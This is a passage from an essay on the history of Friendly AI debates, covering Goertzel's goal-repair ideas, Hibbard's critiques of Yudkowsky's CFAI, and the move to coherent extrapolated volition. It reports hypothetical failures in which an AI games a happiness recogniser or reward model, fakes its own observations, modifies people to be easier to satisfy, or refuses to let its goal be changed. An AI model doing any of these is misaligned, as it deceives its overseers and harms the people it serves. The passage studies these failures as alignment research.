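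Demski and colleagues found this first kind of agent unsatisfying because it decides everything at the start, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict, which was the original difficulty. Their second kind of agent decides each case as it comes, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than one chance in three that it chooses green on the other occasion, it does better by choosing red. Such an agent might want to modify itself into one that plans ahead. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that no such coordination problems arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming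 that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They try to replace it with more detailed assumptions, and they say that theorems of this kind are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

The results also assume that every self-modification does exactly what the agent intended. They show when an agent would not want to change itself, so they are more relevant to Omohundro's argument than to Goertzel's, in which the AI changes its goals by mistake.

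### Goals that grow back

Goertzel has since returned to accidental change in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), which proposes goals about goals that would keep an AI's aims stable or let them change in a moderated way. The stability goal would correct the system whenever a rewrite led it slightly astray, so that it kept getting closer to its intended goals.

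Goertzel extended this to damage and forgetting in *Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 post that summarises a longer mathematical paper. He developed the paper in conversation with Anthropic's Claude and a group of his own AI agents, which were working on how they pursue and update their goals. This is a small example of AIs helping to design the goal systems of AIs like themselves. He credits one of the agents with most of a mathematical result about repair.

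The post begins with a test much like CFAI's test for safeguards. It asks what happens if someone deletes the sentence that expresses a goal, such as honesty, from an AI that seems to value it. If the goal was only "stored", it is gone. If the AI "possesses" the goal, its memories, habits and other processes will rebuild something roughly equivalent, which will control its behaviour as the old goal did. Goertzel thinks most present AI systems would fail this test. A language model can pursue the goal in its prompt or the opposite goal equally well, apart from guardrails that people can usually get around. Developers could give a reinforcement learner a new reward without altering its architecture. He thinks his OmegaClaw agents can possess goals, because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory and guides their later actions.

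His description fits goals that people supply in a prompt better than tendencies that a model acquires in training. Those tendencies aren't written in a single sentence that someone could delete, and they make CFAI's method of self-inspection hard to apply. A language model that helps to train its successor can't check the reason for each of the new model's goals line by line, because training spreads those goals across billions of numbers. Yudkowsky's warning about evolution is more relevant here. Like evolution, training favours whatever improves the measured results, though it doesn't work by blind mutation, and it may not preserve a value that those results don't depend on.

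Goertzel measures mathematically how far a system is from securely having its goal, where zero means that the goal is fully in control. Changes and damage increase this distance, and repair reduces it. The distance shrinks over time only if repair between changes removes more than the next round of change and damage adds.

| What repair does between rounds | What happens to the distance |
|---|---|
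| Halves it | It never exceeds 8 units |
| Removes a fixed 3 units | It grows by 1 unit per round, without limit |

With twice as long to recover between rounds, the first system could halve the distance twice and then take changes of 6 units without exceeding the same limit of 8. Goertzel concludes that preserving values depends partly on scheduling, since an AI can safely make larger changes if it leaves more time between them. He also finds that an AI must both check deliberate changes and repair damage, because without repair it will slowly lose its values through forgetting and tampering, and without checks it can lose them in a single approved change that is too large.

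This is the clearest answer so far to the question Goertzel raised in 2002, because it gives the condition under which small errors stop adding up. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers copy an AI into a sandbox, delete its goal or some of the supporting memories, and time its recovery. Goertzel calls the amount of damage from which a value can recover its "regenerative depth". When he wrote the post, he had not measured this for any of his agents.

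One of his readers pointed out that the measure can't distinguish damage from a justified change of mind. Both move the system away from its present goal, and the repair process would undo both. If programmers corrected an AI's mistaken idea of Friendliness, the AI might restore the old idea if it had held it deeply enough.

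## Bill Hibbard's critique: who defines the values, and how strictly

An AI that kept its goals stable through every rewrite would keep whatever values its makers had put into them. Yudkowsky wanted a design for which it wouldn't matter who the makers were, but Bill Hibbard expected them to be corporations and governments, and thought this would matter a great deal. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), posted on 9 May to SL4 and to a list about artificial general intelligence, raises four objections to CFAI and two shorter documents from the Singularity Institute (SIAI), its guidelines for AI developers and a list of design features.

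Yudkowsky answered that night, and he and Hibbard argued through May. They resumed the argument in 2006 over a single example, a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces.

### Politics and regulation

Hibbard's first objection was that the institute ignored politics. In CFAI, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He instead counted on the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

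Hibbard thought researchers wouldn't choose the AI's values. Someone who wanted to benefit everybody might well make the breakthrough, but wealthy organisations would then buy it, take it from the published research, or already own it because they had funded the work. A government might seize it and forbid publication, as he said the US government had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AI to run on a $5 billion computer and its owners to give it their own values, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. He thought only a public movement could make them do otherwise, and it would have to be strong enough to win regulation and an agency to enforce it.

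Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI chosen values could also give it values that represent humanity fairly, while anyone who doesn't will get an AI that does something they never intended, and will die along with everyone else. He worried about accidents, especially by people with enough computing power to produce an AI they didn't understand. He found it hard to believe that a person skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit or conquest. He argued that such a person would also understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and find a way to cooperate. In that game, two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

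The engineering part of this argument, which is most of it, may be right. But Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the last step, which is about character, and being able to share something fairly doesn't give anyone a reason to share it.

He also listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied on 11 May that several of them weren't his.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was assuming | Hibbard's answer |
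|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", since intelligence involves foreseeing long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but nobody has managed to keep important ones secret for long |
| There will be no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI | He never said so, and his book discusses how to train young AIs and how AIs will evolve |
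| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He never said that building safe AI is easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect them to do this for nuclear power |
| Different designs will have different effects on society, which officials can understand and voters will dispute | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

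On 23 May, Goertzel suggested that the key division was over how quickly AI would develop. If true AI arrived gradually, there would be time for the regulation and careful peer review that Hibbard was exploring. Much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring.

Hibbard used this to organise his answer three days later. He agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very fast, but expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and that point. He thought the first machines might themselves be decades away, because nobody was making real progress on connecting words to experience. In his view, a machine couldn't reason intelligently about horses unless it had linked the word to how horses look, sound and smell. Even a very intelligent machine would then need long experience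 to acquire good judgement, as people do. Meanwhile, whistle-blowers would reveal what the laboratories were building, and a public brought up on science fiction would demand that politicians ban or regulate it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky each accepted that the other would be right if AI developed at the speed the other expected. Hibbard wrote that worrying about regulation would be pointless if the change came too quickly for governments to react. Yudkowsky allowed that programs with large social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics. Hibbard's first objection therefore counts against CFAI's political assumptions, which depend on a forecast, but not against its goal architecture. Events have so far been closer to Hibbard's forecast. Large companies with billion-dollar data centres build the leading AI systems, and the public has watched these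 systems improve for several years. Much faster change could still come later.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every advocate of regulation he had met had failed this challenge. On 29 May Hibbard offered a draft, while admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. It required any machine that could learn and could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The draft defined "learning" as a change in the machine's responses over time, and harmless applications could seek exemptions.

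He suggested several ways to enforce the rule:

- In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could develop such machines. In a looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams.
- Chips above a certain speed would detect when they were part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would stop unless they had an inspection certificate.
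- The police would recruit informers, since a secret project would need many expert designers, some of whom would quarrel or take bribes.
- Treaties would ban military use of machines above the limit, and international inspectors would check compliance, as they do for nuclear technology.

This was specific enough to meet at least part of the challenge. The limit was a guess, and Hibbard pointed out that it would fail if somebody achieved human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second. It would also be outdated now, because a single data-centre chip exceeds 10¹⁵ operations per second on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

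Yudkowsky replied within two hours that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. He thought Hibbard's draft demonstrated the danger, because an AI given the value it chose would kill everyone. A week earlier, the list member Samantha Atkins had dismissed trust in the general public, saying that most Americans couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard thought both messages showed contempt for ordinary people, and compared the debate to his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

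The two sides were arguing about different failures. An election can help decide whose interests an AI should serve, but it can't make a badly chosen value safe. Even a technically perfect method of giving an AI its values doesn't stop its owners from choosing selfish ones.

### Undefined words and missing early values

Hibbard's second objection was that, under the guidelines, the AI would learn its own supergoal using words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", for which the institute had no rigorous standard. His reason was again political. A company could follow every guideline but take "mistaken" to mean "unprofitable". Its AI would then examine its own goals, correct the mistakes it found, and become steadily better at making money.

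Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. He wrote that a finished theory would use only things that exist in the physical world, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI can perform. But he had never meant the guidelines to restrain an unwilling builder. He would be astonished if he could get even fully cooperative people to understand the method, and he saw no chance of forcing it on someone who opposed it.

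The objection shows that the design is incomplete. It gives less reason to think that better definitions would have stopped the company, because a company that is free to misread "mistaken" is also free to ignore an exact definition unless somebody enforces it. If somebody does, Hibbard's regulation is restraining the company, rather than the definition itself.

CFAI's vagueness was also partly deliberate. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to misunderstand Friendliness, and an exact definition would have turned their misunderstanding into a fixed supergoal. Hibbard recognized this motive but thought it had led the institute into a worse danger. He wrote that the institute was so afraid of a mistake in its basic values that it left them ambiguous, which powerful people could exploit. Which danger is worse depends on whether one expects programmers to define Friendliness badly in good faith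 or to exploit an ambiguous definition.

His third objection was about the AI's education. CFAI defines Friendliness by what nearly all human minds share, so an AI would have to understand most of humanity before it could work out what Friendliness requires. Hibbard thought this would take superintelligence. Until then, something else would have to guide the AI's learning, and the institute had left that to the programmers.

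Yudkowsky answered that a young AI shouldn't act in the real world at all. If it had to, it should do what a programmer told it, perhaps with the power to veto, because the programmer would understand people and the world better than it did. He conceded that a theory of Friendly AI isn't finished until it specifies how to teach the AI. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should be kept away from the world, but pointed out that an AI could hardly learn what most people have in common without access to many of them.

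An AI can partly avoid that difficulty by reading, as language models have learned a great deal about people from text before acting on anyone's behalf. Hibbard was wrong if he meant that CFAI gives early learning no guidance, since the programmers' affirmations guide it. But the design has no independent standard for judging those affirmations while the AI is too young to check them. Like the second objection, this one identifies a gap that Yudkowsky admitted, but it doesn't show that the architecture would fail if somebody filled that gap.

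### Whether values need other values

The fourth objection was that CFAI assumed too narrow a model of intelligence. Hibbard accepted that Bayesian reasoning was important but thought intelligence also required sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats behaviour that has brought rewards. The hard part of reinforcement learning is the credit assignment problem, working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward. A chess player who wins on move 40, for example, has to work out whether move 12 or move 31 led to the win. Hibbard believed brains had evolved the ability to reason because it helps solve this problem.

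Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was proposing a non-Bayesian kind of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He added that reinforcement emerges from a Bayesian system that makes decisions. Hibbard denied proposing this. He argued that a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement learning doesn't show that all such learning comes from reasoning, and that in the evolution of brains the learning came first. He said he had meant that the institute's model of intelligence was incomplete, so its theory of safety included abilities any intelligent mind would have anyway, such as modelling its own origins.

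The evolutionary order doesn't determine what an engineer must build first, and the objection does little to weaken the goal architecture. A designer could let an AI learn its skills by reinforcement and still have it choose among plans by their predicted effect on Friendliness. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and says that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. The objection would be serious only if reinforcement also had to supply the motives, as Hibbard believed.

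This is why Hibbard thought the institute was trying to control the wrong part of the mind. He believed designers wouldn't be able to control an AI's thoughts once it had an intellect, so they should make its learning and reasoning accurate, give it well-adjusted teachers, and otherwise put all their effort into its values.

Schoon defended the institute on 14 May by arguing that an AI should understand why it has its values. His main reason was that a seed AI will at some point be better able than its programmers to decide the values of each improved version, and will take over that job. If it only had a list of values to copy, it would have no guidance in situations the list's writers hadn't foreseen. He cited HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, as an example of what happens when designers neglect to give an AI this understanding.

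Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values". Any superior intelligence would understand how value systems work and what each would lead to, because that knowledge is part of an accurate picture of the world. To prefer one system to another, it would also need a standard for comparing the results. HAL understood its crew but valued its own life above theirs. An AI that judges its values to be "good" or "valid" must be using some more basic value, and the institute hadn't said which one.

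Hibbard was right about the logic, but CFAI doesn't depend on his being wrong, since Yudkowsky never claimed to have an argument that would make any possible mind Friendly. Once an AI has been taught values, it can use some of them to correct others, as it does in CFAI's example of the dispute over which side of the road to drive on. Hibbard's principle therefore doesn't refute the architecture, but it does show that the architecture needs moral content from the start, and that the people who supply this content have more influence than Schoon's description of a self-guiding AI suggests.

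### Human happiness as a first value

Hibbard's own proposal was meant to fill the gap that his third objection identified. It worked in roughly this way:

1. Designers train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions, voices and body language.
2. They use its judgements to reinforce a more powerful AI.
3. The AI builds a model of the world and uses it to predict what will make people happy in the long term.
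4. Its simple initial values grow into a rich set of derived ones, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

Hibbard argued that designers could start on this with existing technology, whereas an instruction to be altruistic means nothing to a machine that hasn't yet learned language. His AI's values would also change as people's did. Because it would depend on people for reinforcement, it would have no motive to build a successor that left them out.

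Schoon asked why the simple values would grow in the right direction, and warned that everyone might end up "invaded" by tiny machines that kept their brains blissful. Hibbard replied that drugs don't make people happy in the long term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He said derived values grow by the same process that creates subgoals in the institute's own analysis. That comparison reveals a weakness, because a subgoal serves the goal above it without correcting it. If the initial measure of happiness is slightly wrong, the AI will derive a large and sophisticated set of values that serve the wrong measure.

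Yudkowsky pressed this point against the draft regulation, arguing that an AI could satisfy a detector of happy faces and voices with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. He said that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard retorted that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

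Hibbard's example supports Yudkowsky's position more than his own. Hibbard values the sound because he cares about his wife and it tells him how she is, whereas an AI reinforced by a detector's output may care only about that output.

### The smiling faces

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed to "hard-wire" a learned recogniser of happiness as an AI's basic emotional values, and asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

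Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had discussed the failure of an army experiment with neural networks as though Hibbard had proposed using such networks, which he hadn't. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be better than a human and wouldn't be fooled by a picture. Finally, he objected that he had changed his proposal since 2001.

Yudkowsky retells the army story in *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of forest with tanks and 50 without, and it then sorted another 100 correctly. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source and said the story might not be true.

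Hibbard asked whether the tiny faces were meant to show a failure of intelligence or of Friendliness. In his formal reply he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, because the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he was describing a failure of Friendliness. The AI could easily tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, he argued, but it might still put them in the same category. Suppose its training examples include three human smiles, labeled positive, and some dogs, cats and boats, labeled negative. Years later it encounters a molecular smiley face. It could label the face positive or negative, and either label would fit everything it was taught.

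In *Magical Categories* he added a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them all into positive and negative is

$$2^{2^{65536}}$$

A huge number of these agree with any realistic set of examples. The AI's choice among them depends on how it generalises, and adding computing power doesn't make it generalise as its teachers would.

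This resolves the alleged contradiction, since a mind can distinguish two things perfectly and still want both. Yudkowsky also explained why the AI's later intelligence wouldn't fix the problem. The recogniser is part of the AI itself, not something its designers hand it to inspect and return if faulty. While the AI is young, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody gets a chance to teach it that they don't count.

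By then Hibbard had withdrawn the idea of a hard-wired recogniser. In the version he published in 2004, one set of learning processes identifies humans and their happiness. The people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. A second set learns behaviour that makes those people happy. Hibbard added further refinements and asked Yudkowsky to attack this stronger proposal. For example, the AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill unhappy ones, and would average happiness across people, so it would gain nothing just by increasing their number.

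Yudkowsky thought these refinements did not fix the fault, because an AI whose goal was agreement could build tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard's best reply, on 15 June, was that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in similar ways, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn this consensus if its reinforcement came from agreeing with people.

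Today's AI systems support part of his reply. They easily distinguish a happy person from a drawing of one, and can explain why only the person's happiness matters. The size of Yudkowsky's number is weak evidence of how likely a particular mistake is, because learners don't choose at random among all possible categories. But the reply assumes that the AI seeks agreement from actual people, when it might seek whatever its own recogniser counts as agreement. Developers now train language models with a method related to Hibbard's. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the developers reinforce the answers it scores highly. Too much of this training produces answers that score well but that people don't like, so a recogniser can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail when another system is trained to score well on it.

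Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, objected that even an AI that recognised happiness perfectly could switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognise this as "long-term life satisfaction", which includes love, activity and meaningful work. Powell said he differed from the AI because he cared about what people say they want, while the AI's only goal was to make them happy.

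Hibbard eventually accepted a criticism close to Powell's. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI of the kind he had proposed would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with identifying the general problem, and considered the smiley-face argument moot now that he had admitted the true error. Yudkowsky had raised the same danger on SL4 in 2004, about an AI that aimed to satisfy human wishes.

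By 2012 Hibbard had also changed his technical approach. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he tried to prevent an AI from deluding itself, for instance by altering its own observations to make its results look good. He defined the AI's goals in terms of a model of its environment, which it learns through interaction, so it gains nothing by faking an observation. This resembles CFAI's idea of aiming at something outside the AI, though Hibbard thought his approach would work only under some assumptions about the environment.

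### What Hibbard thought the 2004 proposal had fixed

Yudkowsky replaced CFAI's definition of Friendliness with coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard called the new theory an improvement but thought it answered only one of his four objections.

| Objection from 2003 | Fixed by 2005? | Hibbard's reason |
|---|---|---|
| It neglects politics | No | It advises people not to fight over the AI's design, and doesn't say how to stop others from building an unsafe one |
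| It relies on undefined words | Yes | It no longer needs "valid", "good" or "mistaken" |
| It gives early learning no values | No | A mature system works out what humanity wants, but nothing is specified to reinforce its development |
| It confuses intelligence with safety | No | It makes prediction a special part of the safety theory, though every intelligent system predicts |

Hibbard thought that, with that last confusion removed, the new theory was much like his own. Under both, an AI would combine the wishes or feelings of all humans and look far ahead. The main difference was that his AI would keep interacting with people, whereas he understood Yudkowsky's system to calculate humanity's wishes once and then use the result.

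Hibbard also saw an inconsistency in how the system would recognise people's emotions. Yudkowsky made fun of AIs that mistook smiley faces for happiness, yet expected his own system to notice if humans were screaming. It is fair to ask for an explanation, though a system that uses screams as a warning is less vulnerable to such mistakes than one that treats smiles as its goal.

Hibbard raised another new objection, to the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But the theorem doesn't imply that the safety of a particular AI is one of them. He also relied on Roger Penrose's claim, which most logicians reject, that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans. Still, it was sensible to look for a problem related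 to incompleteness. The obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 comes from Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's.

His main complaint was still political. He doubted that the institute could finish before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and thought that if it did, the government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and whose work the government later suppressed. And if Yudkowsky's system failed to find a coherent answer and declined to create a superintelligence, someone else could still build one by another method.

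In May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If it didn't, he asked how anyone would enforce the design without government action. He was still campaigning in 2023, when *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected his article calling for AI on the internet to be transparent, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his writings.

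## Why Yudkowsky declared the design obsolete

Yudkowsky had already lost confidence in his own plans when Hibbard posted his critique of CFAI on 9 May 2003. He later dated this change to late 2002, about a year and a half after he released CFAI. In 2004 he published a replacement for its definition of Friendliness, and in 2009 he told readers that the whole document was obsolete.

This was his second change of mind about AI and morality, and it is easy to confuse with the first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he recalls making a huge philosophical mistake at sixteen, which convinced him that he only had to build a powerful self-improving AI and let it act on its own. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He turned 21 in September 2000, the month he began the piece that became CFAI. That November, he wrote that he had got over his earlier attitude and could now phrase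 everything about Friendliness in terms of cause and effect. CFAI came out of this first change of mind, so his comments on his teenage mistakes aren't a judgement of CFAI.

### The realisation of late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the second change. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI proposals of "Eliezer1997", his name for his 1997 self, and saw what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He compares them to a gun that he had planned to build, load and fire at his own head.

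Yudkowsky credits "Eliezer2001", the younger self who wrote CFAI, with noticing the problem of Friendly AI, but faults him for not stopping when he did. The younger Yudkowsky had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and he claimed to have allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. Yudkowsky suspects that he didn't want to delay the Singularity, the expected arrival of minds more intelligent than humans. He also didn't want to admit that he wasn't ready to write code. Anyone in the field who admits this loses the respect of both the public and other researchers, and he had absorbed the same attitude. Above all, failure hadn't felt real to him. Yudkowsky compares this to teenagers who know that car accidents kill people but don't bother with seat belts.

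The essay doesn't mention CFAI, but the description fits part of it. CFAI told designers to assume that the programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes, and offered mechanisms for the AI to repair them. A team that trusted those mechanisms could start work before it fully understood the problem. By late 2002 Yudkowsky no longer accepted this. He decided that he could only have saved himself by saying, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He reasoned that people who don't know the rules can't work out the penalty for their ignorance. The same applies to repair mechanisms, because they help only with mistakes that leave them working, and a team that doesn't understand its AI can't tell which mistakes those are.

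Yudkowsky credits the change to an "insight into optimization", which he doesn't explain in the essay. The 2004 paper gives a hint, where he says that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the system than artificial intelligence. The new name describes something that pushes the world towards whatever target it has, without suggesting a mind that might reconsider if the target is wrong.

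His standards of proof also rose, though the 2008 essay doesn't discuss mathematics. In 2002 he had told Smigrodzki that Friendliness should be at least as stable as any human's morality. By 2004 he was warning readers that the technical side of Friendly AI required "actual math". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he wanted guarantees that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications. One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gave an example of an error such guarantees would have to exclude. If a number overflowed its allotted memory, the value an AI placed on cheesecake might jump from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰.

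Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the new policy in the comments. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would probably finish after somebody else had built the first powerful AI. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome. That addresses Legg's worry about losing a race, at least for someone deciding whether to launch a dangerous system of their own, but not his worry about missing important things. The latter looks stronger now, because today's leading systems are trained networks whose goals nobody writes down, and a theory of how to write down a goal is hard to apply to them.

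### A new definition of the target

Yudkowsky presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to one part of the theory, the part that defines what a Friendly AI is trying to do. He now divided Friendly AI into three problems:

1. Keep a precisely specified target fixed while the AI rewrites itself. He thought this was fairly straightforward in theory, years before he ran into the Löbian obstacle.
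2. Choose something nice for the AI to do. He rated this as moderately difficult.
3. Find a kind of target that doesn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident. He thought this was the hardest.

In CFAI, a single mechanism often had to deal with several of these problems. External reference semantics, for example, was supposed to stop the AI from tampering with its goal, let the programmers correct the goal, and give the AI something for the goal to be about. The 2004 paper is mostly about the second problem. Yudkowsky warned that it described what he wanted, not how to build it, so it could replace the definition of Friendliness in CFAI but not most of CFAI's architecture.

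The new definition starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

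He then extends this beyond missing facts. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

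Yudkowsky invented provisional measures for three ways such extrapolations can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred will refuse a banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" in the name means. In measuring agreement, a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It should also be easier for people's future selves to block something than to demand it. For example, the AI might extrapolate people alive today so far that they become almost unrecognisable, and find an 80 per cent chance that these future selves would value cheesecake enormously,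 for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a description of a pleasant world to live in with the AI's starting procedure. The rules about agreement described such a world, but the AI needed only a procedure for starting out, under which it would first ask humanity what should replace that procedure. If the starting procedure required compromise on everything, people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement. He left the old text in and announced in the middle of the paper that it was "already obsolete".

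### What changed and what stayed

| | CFAI (2001) | The 2004 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI starts | The programmers' moral statements | Models of everyone alive |
| Which parts of a person count | Traits that people share | Whatever the person would want to count |
| Extra weight for altruism | Yes, the AI often strengthens the emotions behind it | Only if people would want that |
| If people's wishes conflict | The AI uses its other principles, or perhaps a majority vote | It leaves the matter open, and shuts down if it finds no agreement at all |
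| What programmers may do once it is running | Correct its idea of Friendliness | Stop it, until a final decision to let it go |

The third row shows the biggest moral change. CFAI's AI was supposed to reach the altruism of an ideal reasoner. By 2004, Yudkowsky thought that programmers shouldn't favour compassion over hatred in advance. That preference is already a moral judgement, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate it along with everything else. He kept CFAI's approach as a fallback. If humanity's volition turned out badly, the programmers could abandon the attempt and try again with an idealised human who had "an initial push toward altruism". He would allow them about three tries. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and he thought more would amount to picking the result they liked.

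The last row describes a change in how people correct the AI. In CFAI, the programmers and the AI kept comparing their ideas of Friendliness as partners. Yudkowsky now thought that programmers who adjusted a running system would be taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

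Yudkowsky kept the principle that the programmers should follow a strategy they would want a different team to follow, but applied it to a harder case. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were brilliant, cautious and afraid of making a mistake. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to study the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to consult a wiser version of itself, and to include the rest of the world in case its own people were wrong. Reusing CFAI's comparison with a laser, he also argued that rival groups' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add together.

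Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity proved selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. This worried Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the paper, and he wanted the design to rule it out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can't find a list of inalienable rights anywhere except in people's minds, so the programmers would have to write their own list and impose it on everybody. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

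Rovner, a libertarian, would have preferred an AI that gave each individual their own wish. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but an individual procedure could never be undone. An individual procedure might also harm infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn the baby into something else.

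This is a strong argument against fixing a list of rights forever, but it doesn't make the starting procedure neutral. The programmers still decide that everyone alive counts, that the dead and chimpanzees don't count at first, and how to model people growing up together. Yudkowsky accepted this and wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

The paper also contains Yudkowsky's first extended judgement of the ideas behind CFAI. He wrote that his first attempt at the theory was "not even close" to right, though he thought he had asked the right question: what happens if the programmers make a mistake? His younger self had also seen that an AI with a fixed goal won't let anyone change that goal, and had looked for a correctable goal that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. Yudkowsky says he knew the relevant mathematics at the time but not the standard names,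 so he made up silly ones.

He added that nothing he had tried to write in the past three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it. That period began in May 2001, the month before CFAI's release, so by his account both CFAI and the paper that replaced it were already out of date when they came out. Calling a paper obsolete is therefore a weaker criticism from Yudkowsky than it would be from most authors.

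### From wanting to deciding

In his SL4 reply to Ames on 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained in three steps how the new proposal would keep an AI from altering people to make them easy to satisfy.

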